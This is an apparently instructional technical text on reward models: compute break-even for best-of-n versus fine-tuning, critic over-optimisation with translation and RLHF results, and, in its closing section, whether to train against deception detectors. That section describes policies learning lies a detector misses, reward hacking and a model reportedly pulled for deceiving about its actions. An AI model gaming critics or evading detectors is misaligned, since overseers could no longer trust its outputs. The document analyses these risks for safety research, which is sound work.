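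The critic's computation is easy to undercount. *Linguistic Generalizability* gives a total of 6.1 × 10¹² operations for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that writes two answers and a 72-billion-parameter critic that scores them. Its formula counts four operations per critic parameter for each answer, regardless of length. But reading takes two operations per parameter for each token, so an average answer of 921 tokens takes 1,842 operations per parameter. Correcting this makes the total about 44 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the critic.

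Long prompts reduce the compute best-of-16 needs relative to a plain answer, because software can process the prompt once per model and reuse the result for all 16 answers. With a 2,000-token prompt, best-of-16 then takes eight times as much compute as a plain answer instead of 32 times.

### What the count leaves out

To estimate training costs, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that an A100 graphics card rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. On those assumptions, the hypothetical training run would take 86 hours on one card and cost about $130. Best-of-16 would add about 83 cents per thousand answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar real run, in which GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model took about 28 hours on one H100, a faster card. That figure is only meant for rough planning.

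Generation uses hardware less efficiently than training because the policy produces tokens one after another. If generation ran at a quarter of the efficiency of the other steps, the break-even point would fall from 155,000 answers to 95,000, because generation makes up almost half of best-of-16's extra work but only a sixth of the work in the training run.

Labour can easily cost more than all of this. If a training run takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, the developer has to serve about six million more answers to recover it. Failed runs add to the cost. Best-of-n needs some engineering but has few settings to tune.

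*ML-Agent* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks at a total cost of $323. Two-thirds of that went on example runs by GPT-4o-mini, and only $29 went on reinforcement learning. The developers calculate that the model typically pays for itself within a few thousand runs compared with prompting strong models, but they don't compare its cost with that of best-of-n.

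Best-of-n also delays the first word. If the policy generates 80 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about six seconds, but an ordinary chatbot can display the text as it is generated. With best-of-n, the user sees nothing until every answer is complete and the critic has scored them all. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait but can't remove it. A fine-tuned policy can stream its answer at normal speed, and a steered one can stream more slowly.

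In the usual 16-bit format, each 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, so best-of-n and steering need an extra 16 gigabytes for the critic for as long as the service runs. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per policy parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or about 128 gigabytes. The critic and the reference model add 32 gigabytes, but all of this memory is needed only during the training run.

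A fine-tuned policy needs another training run each time the critic changes, and the break-even count starts again. If a team revises its critic every month and serves 50,000 answers a month, the hypothetical run never recovers its cost, even if the service lasts for years.

### One critic in three places

Few experiments use the same critic for several purposes and report the resources each requires. A useful early one comes from machine translation, where researchers already had critics trained on human ratings. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) used such critics to filter training data, supply rewards for PPO, and choose among finished translations. The policy was T5-Large, a small model by current standards.

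The main critic, COMET-QE, scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence. A related critic, COMET, also needs a human translation as a reference. The experiments used two large, noisy datasets, one with 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and the other with more than 40 million English–French pairs. They also used two smaller datasets, with 215,000 and 242,000 pairs.

For the large datasets, COMET-QE scored every pair, and the researchers kept the best 500,000 for German and 300,000 for French. This filtering makes the critic a loss term. They then either fine-tuned the policy further with PPO or had it write 100 candidates for each sentence and returned the one the critic scored highest. The table shows the German results with COMET-QE as the critic throughout. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation, and BLEURT is another learned metric, which none of these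 methods optimised.

| Use of the critic | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 84.4 | 39.5 | 74.7 |
| Filtering the data | 35.5 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| Filtering, then PPO | 36.0 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Filtering, then best-of-100 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| All three | 32.7 | 87.3 | 53.2 | 76.3 |

Best-of-100 easily got the best critic score but lowered BLEU by four points. PPO improved the critic score less but did not lower BLEU. The difference was greater on the French data, where PPO raised BLEU from 35.6 to 36.3 and best-of-100 lowered it to 30.0.

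For French, filtering the training data helped more than either of the other methods. It raised BLEU from 31.5 to 35.6, while a random subset of the same size did not produce a similar gain. Filtering also helped PPO. When Ramos and colleagues used COMET-QE as the reward without filtering the German data, BLEU ended at 34.2, lower than with no critic.

Adding PPO before selection recovered part of the lost word overlap. The results were most even with minimum Bayes risk decoding, a second selection method that compares each candidate with all the others and returns the one with the highest average score. With COMET as the critic for German, this method scored 33.6 on BLEU and 76.5 on BLEURT without PPO, and 34.9 and 76.9 after PPO with the same critic.

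The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with filtering is significantly better than choosing among finished translations. That conclusion depends on how much weight BLEU deserves, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. With COMET-QE as the critic, best-of-100 selection had the higher COMET score on all four datasets. Its BLEURT score was higher on two, equal on one and lower on one. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related, so they may share some errors, and no human raters compared the methods. The methods also generated text differently. The PPO policy used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, while selection chose among random samples, which the researchers had found to be of lower quality.

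Their running times, on a single graphics card, make it possible to calculate break-even points from real measurements.

| Dataset | PPO training | Test set, PPO policy | Test set, best-of-100 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large | 288 min | 5 min | 183 min | 4,900 sentences |
| English–French, large | 242 min | 3 min | 50 min | 7,700 sentences |
| English–German, small | 354 min | 13 min | 455 min | 6,500 sentences |
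| English–French, small | 403 min | 16 min | 625 min | 5,700 sentences |

These figures are far below 155,000 because the training runs were short and 100 candidates take a lot of compute. They exclude any time spent finding good settings. Minimum Bayes risk decoding took only 6% to 16% longer than best-of-100, even though it compares every candidate with every other.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

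*WebGPT* (2021) uses human raters to compare the two methods. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people doing this, then used the same reward model for PPO and best-of-n. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points.

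This comparison uses the same critic for both methods but not the same amount of computation, since best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at every question. The researchers also suggest that repeated attempts are especially valuable on the web, because any one search may miss a good page and the critic can judge what each attempt found. They had trained the critic mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the PPO model's answers. PPO also needed tuning, unlike best-of-n.

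A weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of training. Tuning the imitation model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between it and the PPO model.

Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves the critic with less variety to choose from. In the toy case, for example, a policy that always answers B has a mean score of 1, well above the reference model's 0.4. Taking the best of 16 draws leaves its score at 1 but raises the reference model's to 1.81.

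A gentler training run avoids this. If the policy reaches the target distribution at $\beta = 1$ and best-of-4 sampling is then applied, the mean score is 1.83, compared with 1.02 for training alone and 1.10 for best-of-4 alone. So the combination can work well when the policy's outputs stay varied and the critic is accurate. WebGPT may have lacked one or both of these conditions.

Later researchers have tried to train the policy specifically for best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual aim of training a policy to match the target in a single draw. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares several training rules, including one that gives credit only to the best answer in each group, equal to its margin over the second best. In a toy-case group of A, A, B and C, only C gets credit, and its credit is 1. A group of four B's gets no credit,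 so this rule does less to reinforce always answering B.

Bhatnagar's study directly measures the trade-off between cost and quality, though for images instead of text. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with a public version that other researchers had trained with a variant of GRPO. The reward came from GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image shows the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Bhatnagar tested both models on 398 new prompts.

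The GenEval reward could be used both to train the model and to select images on the 258 prompts whose objects it could recognise. One image from the base model was correct for 27.2% of these prompts, the best of 16 by the GenEval reward for 43.2%, and one image from the trained model for 54.6%. Training with this critic therefore improved accuracy more than selecting with it, although one of the two automatic judges resembled the reward and tended to favour the trained model. On a second task, rendering written text, selecting from only about six base-model images was enough to match a version trained with the same reward.

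When best-of-16 used an independent vision-language model as the critic, people judged the selected image correct for 70.4% of the 398 prompts, compared with 75.9% for a single image from the trained model. The trained model's lead came entirely from the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, where it was ahead by 37 percentage points. On the rest, best-of-16 was slightly ahead, but the difference could be chance.

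The base model usually got positions wrong, so best-of-n often had no correct image to select. In up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, and the base model solved three that the trained model didn't. With 1,024 tries, the base model still solved only half of the 20. For such prompts, best-of-n needs too many samples to be a practical alternative to training.

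Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds of computation per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image. At that rate, generating one image instead of 16 saves enough computation over about 134,000 prompts to offset 1,000 hours of training on a single graphics card. The public model reportedly took 2,000 hours, which doubles the number of prompts needed. These numbers don't apply to language models, but the split between prompts probably does. A developer can check for it by measuring, for each kind of prompt, how often a set of 16 answers contains a good one.

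Theory also suggests that neither method is always better. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simple model in which training data produce a spread of numerical predictions and a judge selects among $k$ of them. With a perfect judge and large $k$, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, because the closest of $k$ scattered predictions is typically about $1/k$ away from the right value. Under some conditions, extra draws then reduce the error more than extra training data would. That advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, and with a poor enough judge, more draws eventually increase the error.

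*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-$n$ with supervised fine-tuning on generating bit strings. Fine-tuning has the advantage when the model can represent the correct rule, because it handles long answers better. When the model can't represent the rule, best-of-$n$ can learn faster, depending on what the model gets wrong. Both results come from simplified problems, so they help explain experiments but aren't enough to choose $n$ for a real system.

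### If a filter is enough, why train?

A filter needs few extra draws to enforce a rule that most answers already follow. At an acceptance rate of 50%, redrawing doubles the compute needed for generation. At 90% it adds 11%, and at 99.9% it adds 0.1%.

Redwood Research built an argument on this when it announced its injury filter. The team had planned to fine-tune the generator until it no longer needed a filter, which would have required new reinforcement-learning methods for very high reliability. It then decided that the main benefit would be lower sampling costs, and that there was an easier way to get it:

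1. Train the generator with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method until 99.9% of its answers are acceptable.
2. Add the classifier to the generator as a second output layer, so that it can reuse the generator's computation.
3. Reject the remaining 0.1% and draw again.

The second step is essential because a separate critic as large as the policy would double the cost of each answer, even if it never rejected one. The team hadn't built the combined model and expected sharing the network to make it slightly worse. Arora and colleagues found a small drop in quality of this kind with DIRECTOR. Anthropic's estimate that its probe-based filter adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude suggests that cheap classification is realistic.

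Training also seems to add little here because the reward doesn't penalize violations that the classifier misses. Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 answers break the rule and the classifier misses two of them. Filtering removes the other 1,998. Training against the same classifier could eliminate the same 1,998. The trained policy would then be as reliable as the filtered one and would need fewer draws.

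The argument for training is that a policy may learn more than the classifier's exact boundary. If it learns to avoid injuries in general, it may also stop producing the two cases the classifier missed. But it could instead learn new violations that the classifier misses. Only a test independent of the classifier can show which has happened.

Training with the critic also has practical advantages over filtering. People who download a model can remove a filter more easily than they can change the model's trained behavior. A trained model can also give acceptable answers to prompts for which the original model would never produce one. Developers can also use the critic earlier than Redwood's argument assumes. Korbak and colleagues got better results from using feedback throughout pretraining than from introducing it near the end.

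Redwood later added a note saying that these questions were more subtle than it had thought and that it no longer completely stood by its claims. The arithmetic about how much compute sampling takes is still correct. But it remains doubtful whether saving compute is the main benefit of training, and the announcement contains no experiment that tests this.

### A decision table

The traffic figures below come from the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter example, with computation as the only cost. They should be higher if training needs much labour, and lower if the critic is much larger than the policy.

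| Answers served before the critic changes | Latency | Access to the policy | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 100,000 | Users can wait for a complete answer | Text only | Best-of-n, with n between 4 and 16 |
| Up to a few million | Answers must stream | Token probabilities | Steering, with a critic that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass |
| Any number, for a rule that most answers already follow | Answers must stream | Text, or internal activations for a probe | A threshold filter with a small classifier |
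| Several hundred thousand or more | Users can wait | Weights | Fine-tuning, with best-of-n added for difficult prompts |
| Several million or more | Answers must stream | Weights | Fine-tuning |
| Many millions, with a critic that will stay the same for the life of the model | Any | Training data and the whole training run | A loss term, followed by fine-tuning if the policy's own answers still show errors |
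| Unknown, because other people will run the model | Outside the developer's control | Weights | A loss term or fine-tuning, since users can remove a filter |

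## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation of the critic

The break-even figures all assume that a higher score means a better answer. Suppose instead that the critic is wrong about one answer in the toy case. C still scores 2, but it contains a serious mistake and its true quality is −1. The scores of A and B are correct. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Critic's mean score | Mean true quality |
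|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1.51 | −0.20 |

A second draw helps a little, because B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.32 while C's rises from 0.10 to 0.19. With more draws, C displaces B, since best-of-n returns C whenever it appears. At n = 8 the user gets C 57% of the time, and the answers are worse than the reference model's, although the critic's mean score has almost quadrupled. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since the target distribution at $\beta = 1$ has a mean score of 1.02 but a true quality of −0.10.

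### Why a high score is partly error

Write the critic's score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the critic's error. Selecting for high $s$ favours answers with high $q$, but it also favours answers with high $e$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, an answer that scores above average exceeds the average quality by only a fraction of that margin:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

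When answer quality and the critic's error have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is typically one point better than average, and the other point is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

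Under these assumptions the critic exaggerates the improvement, but true quality never falls. It can fall only if the critic's errors get worse as scores rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the critic's training data, the critic may learn that more length is always better. A policy can then write answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

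### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgments of quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these pairs to train smaller critics with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller critics and scored the results with the gold model.

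Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from a starting point of zero, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the critic. The constant $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later decline, and $b$ was smaller for larger critics. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses all its gain at twice its peak distance, or four times the KL divergence, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

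Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so policies with the same divergence can be damaged by different amounts. Switching from British to American spelling moves a policy away from the reference model without making it better or worse, while a small change in the wrong place can do a lot of harm. In the toy case, the threshold filter that passes B and C has a KL divergence of 1.20 and a true quality of 0.33. The target distribution at $\beta = 0.5$ has almost the same divergence, 1.21, but a true quality of −0.52. The filter does better because it doesn't favour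 C over B.

The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation. The experiments can't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a critic.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

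### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under this assumption, two separate limits apply to the improvement.

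- A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
- A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt, even a perfect choice among those can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on average.

The lower of the two limits caps the gain, so the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$. Adding data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only 38%.

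To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each critic, they found the peak gold score as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest critic and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. The evidence that the peak grows slowly with $M$ is convincing, but the square root in $\sqrt{\log M}$ is less certain, especially since $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

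The formula suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give an actual limit because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, $p = 1$ gives a limit of 13.3, which best-of-n would reach at about 1.6 million draws. With $p = 0.001$, the limit is 6.4, which best-of-n would reach at about 1,600 draws. Aouad and colleagues simulated KL-penalised training by reweighting stored answers, so they haven't yet tested the rule on a trained policy.

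### Over-optimisation at generation time

In the toy case, true quality under best-of-n is $2 \times 0.9^n - 0.7^n - 1$, which rises to a single peak at n = 2. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, average true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, from rising to falling, as here, or from falling to rising. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for a higher one at a larger n.

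Soft best-of-n makes the selection less aggressive. It draws n answers, as before, but picks answer $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(r_j/\beta)}.$$

A very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one removes the critic's influence. As n grows, the distribution approaches the RLHF target for the same $\beta$. In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, true quality approaches −0.10, compared with −1 under ordinary best-of-n. With two draws, however, softening lowers true quality from 0.13 to 0.09.

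Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this trade-off through regret, the gap in average true quality between the best possible policy and the one in use. For soft best-of-n they prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{critic}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right) + 2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{critic}}-1}{n}\right)} + \beta\log C_{\text{true}}.$$

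Here $R$ is the highest possible score. $C_{\text{critic}}$ is 1 divided by the reference probability of the critic's favourite answers, and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the same for the answers that are really best. The critic's error enters through

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{(q-r)^2/\beta}\right],$$

which is close to the mean squared error when $\beta$ is large and to the largest squared error when $\beta$ is small. Ordinary best-of-n has no third term, but its first term contains the critic's single worst error. Softening reduces the first term and adds the third, so it is worthwhile only if the critic is bad enough.

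The bound on regret is too loose for choosing $\beta$. In the toy case with unlimited draws, the bound is 16.2 for ordinary best-of-n and 15.6 for soft best-of-n at $\beta = 1$, while the actual regrets are 2 and 1.10.

Experiments support the general conclusion. Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter policy and had a language model judge true quality. With a weak critic, quality fell at large n, but softening reduced the drop. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the highest-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They tuned the temperature using true scores, which a developer would have to collect in a calibration run.

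Another approach is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small predictor to reproduce the critic's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the score at selection time for unusual answers, where the predictor matches those features poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n first improved and then got worse as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. The risk is that the method also penalises good answers that are unusual.

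### Why the judge must be a different critic

Suppose a developer selects or trains with a critic whose score is $q + e$, where $q is quality and $e$ is the critic's error. If the developer measures the result with the same critic, the measured gain is the gain in quality plus the increase in $e$, and the developer can't separate them. A second critic with score $q + e'$ measures the gain in quality plus the increase in $e'$. If $e'$ is unrelated to $e$ and $q$, selection leaves it unchanged on average, so the second critic's measured gain equals the gain in quality on average.

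If the two critics' errors are correlated, some of the exaggeration carries over to the second critic's scores. Suppose quality $q$ and the critics' errors $e$ and $e'$ are normally distributed with equal variances, and selection raises the first critic's average score by two points but quality by only one. The second critic's average rises by 1 point if its errors are independent of the first critic's, but by 1.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. So the judge has to be a different model from the critic and make different mistakes.

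Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem in machine translation, where they call it metric interference. In one experiment, three learned critics each chose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and the researchers trained a copy of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, on each selection. These are the English–Chinese results, with lower scores better for MetricX:

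| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| COMETKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | **26.16** |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 23.07 |

Each learned critic scored the model trained on the data it had selected highest. Filtering very probably helped, since all the critics and BLEU scored the filtered models above the random baseline. But a developer who looked only at xCOMET would choose a different filter from one who looked only at MetricX.

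The distortion was greater when a critic chose among finished translations. With COMET as the selector, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2 and BLEURT fell slightly. With BLEURT as the selector, BLEURT rose and COMET fell slightly. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern. When one of them, Prometheus 2, chose the translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell.

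Pombal and colleagues also compared individual translations before and after selection by COMET. Translations whose overlap with the human reference hadn't changed still gained almost two COMET points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a gain that large would mean people preferred the new system about 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT, which correlates strongly with COMET, also inflated COMET scores, though by less. Human ratings from a translation competition confirmed that COMET overrated translations chosen with its help. This casts some doubt on the high COMET scores that Ramos and colleagues found for selection, because they selected with the closely related COMET-QE.

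The toy case shows how a related judge can mislead. Suppose a second critic scores C at 1, which is less wrong than the first critic's 2. The second critic's average score still rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.94 at n = 8, while true quality falls from 0.10 to −0.20.

A held-out critic needs different training data and preferably a different base model, and it should not be used to choose training text, reward the policy or select answers. It also loses some independence if the developer uses it to pick the best of 50 checkpoints, because the choice will partly reflect the critic's errors. A final check on fresh prompts, preferably by people, avoids this problem. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction for cases where no independent critic is available. Their method learns to predict the affected critic's score from several other metrics, using systems that the critic didn't influence. The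 corrected scores ranked translations more accurately for most language pairs, but the method can't be used without those other metrics and unaffected systems.

### Stopping sooner

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, with a smaller n or a shorter training run. Choosing how much less requires independent ratings at several settings, and detecting serious damage takes far fewer ratings than finding the best setting. In the toy case, about 55 ratings per setting are enough to make the drop from n = 1 to n = 8 twice its standard error. Showing with the same confidence that n = 2 is better than n = 1 would take about 3,500. A developer can therefore rule out values of n that do clear harm and choose a small one from the rest.

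Stopping training early limits over-optimisation but can't improve the critic. If the policy needs a large change to become useful, its actual quality may peak before it is good enough.

A KL penalty often works much like early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the critic's score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They describe the two methods as equivalent in effect, but caution that this may depend on the training settings.

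A penalty can also fail completely. For the RLHF target, the rate at which average true quality changes with $1/\beta$ is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[q\,r] - \mathbb{E}[q]\,\mathbb{E}[r],$$

which is the covariance between true quality and the critic's score. For the toy reference model, it is 0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04. Even a very weak push towards high scores lowers true quality, and every finite $\beta$ gives a worse result than leaving the model alone. Best-of-2 still helps slightly because it uses only the order of the scores and so favours C less strongly. Developers can check for this before training by having people rate a few hundred of the reference model's answers and comparing the ratings with the critic's scores. A negative covariance is a good reason not to train. A positive one doesn't guarantee success, because it can turn negative as the policy changes.

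### Several critics

If critics make different mistakes, combining their scores can cancel some of them. Suppose a second critic in the toy case gives A and B the same scores as the first but correctly scores C at −1. C's average score is then 0.5 and its minimum is −1. Both are below B's score of 1, so best-of-n now selects B. If the second critic also gives C a score of 2, neither the average nor the minimum helps.

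Taking the minimum of the critics' scores is more cautious than averaging them, because one low score is enough to give an answer a low combined score. However, one mistaken critic can then block a good answer. Both methods require running every critic, whereas averaging the critics' weights leaves only one model to run.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these methods using critics from successive rounds of training. With 70-million-parameter critics, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using only the newest. With 160-million-parameter critics, the average and the minimum did much better and came close to the best method in the study. All the models were very small, and because the critics had trained on answers from different policies, the results may not apply to an ensemble trained on one dataset.

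### Retraining the critic

The best method in that study was to retrain the critic on labels from every round so far. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new critic on the new labels and all the earlier ones.
4. They reset the policy to its original weights and trained it by PPO against the new critic.

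This works because the new labels cover the kinds of answer that exploited the previous critic. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If their reinforcement-learning curve restarts in each of $k$ rounds covering a total distance $d$, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two should then help as much as going from two to four.

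Resetting the policy was important. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, an over-optimised policy usually failed to recover, even with a better critic. Most of the effort in retraining goes into collecting new labels, which in practice have to come from people or a more reliable critic because the old critic's labels would repeat its mistakes.

### An added supervised loss

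DPO can shift probability to a bad answer that its stored pairs leave out, as the earlier example with B and C showed. To prevent this, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\,\log p(y^+),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the new term. In their own three-answer example, DPO alone can give half the probability to the worst answer, which the only pair in the dataset leaves out. With the new term, the preferred answer gets all of it. DPO already contains an implicit KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues explain that its coefficient changes only the size of each example's gradient, while the supervised term also changes its direction. They derive the loss from a cautious objective, in which the policy has to do well under the least favourable critic that still fits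 the data reasonably well. The guarantee holds only for policies whose answers the dataset covers well.

In experiments with two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models, adding the loss made the probability of preferred answers fall less and gave better results than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks. But the extra term trains the model to imitate whichever answers the labels favour, so if the judges in the toy case had preferred C to B, it would make C more likely.

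### Remedies for each use

| Use of the critic | Remedy to try first | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter | Rate accepted answers independently and adjust the threshold | Require a second critic with different errors to accept the answer too |
| Best-of-n | Reduce n | Soften the choice, or combine critics |
| Steering | Raise $\beta$ or cap the reward for each token | Steer fewer tokens, or retrain the value function |
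| Reinforcement learning | Stop early, using a held-out critic | Retrain the critic on new samples and reset the policy |
| DPO | Add a supervised loss on good answers | Collect new pairs from the current policy |
| Weighting or filtering training text | Have people check a sample of the scores | Correct the critic and score the text again |

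## Deciding whether to train against a safety detector

Developers build detectors for deception and other misconduct, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. They can use a detector's scores for training or keep it out of training as an independent check. Training against a deception detector may weaken it as a check, because a policy can improve its score by producing lies that the detector misses. This is harder to notice than over-optimisation of an ordinary reward model, where people can often see the damage in padded or repetitive answers.

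### The case for training

A filter doesn't make the model less likely to lie, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is exposed to the lies it would have caught. An agent may also do harm before the detector has checked the transcript. Training against the detector can make the behaviour itself rarer and also reduce the number of outputs that have to be redrawn.

Training without the detector can also encourage lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that preference training rewards whatever looks right to the people comparing answers. If they prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer, the policy learns to lie, and using the detector only for monitoring does not remove that incentive.

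Some experimental evidence supports using a monitor in training. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a language model checked an agent's written reasoning for cheating on coding tasks. Adding this monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents as long as the optimisation was light.

### The case for holding the detector out

A clean test result is informative only if a deceptive model would probably have failed the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is systematically deceptive, and has a test that flags 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

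$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 1.3\%.$$

Now suppose the developer trains every model against the detector until they all pass. If this makes half of the deceptive models honest and leaves the other half deceptive but undetected, the chance that a model is deceptive falls from 20% to 10%. A passing score gives no further information, because every model gets one.

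This comparison makes the held-out test look somewhat better than it is. A model fails the test 23% of the time, and the developer then has to respond. One option is to train again from scratch and keep the first model that passes, which is a threshold filter applied to whole models. If the runs are independent, the model that passes still has only a 1.3% chance of being deceptive. But runs that use the same data often have the same fault. If a recipe makes every model deceptive, each run still has a 5% chance of passing, and there is an even chance that at least one of 14 runs will pass. A safer option is to use the failure to find the cause and correct the data or the reward.

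*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it uses the failed tests as the reward, passing them later will be much weaker evidence of honesty than passing them the first time would have been.

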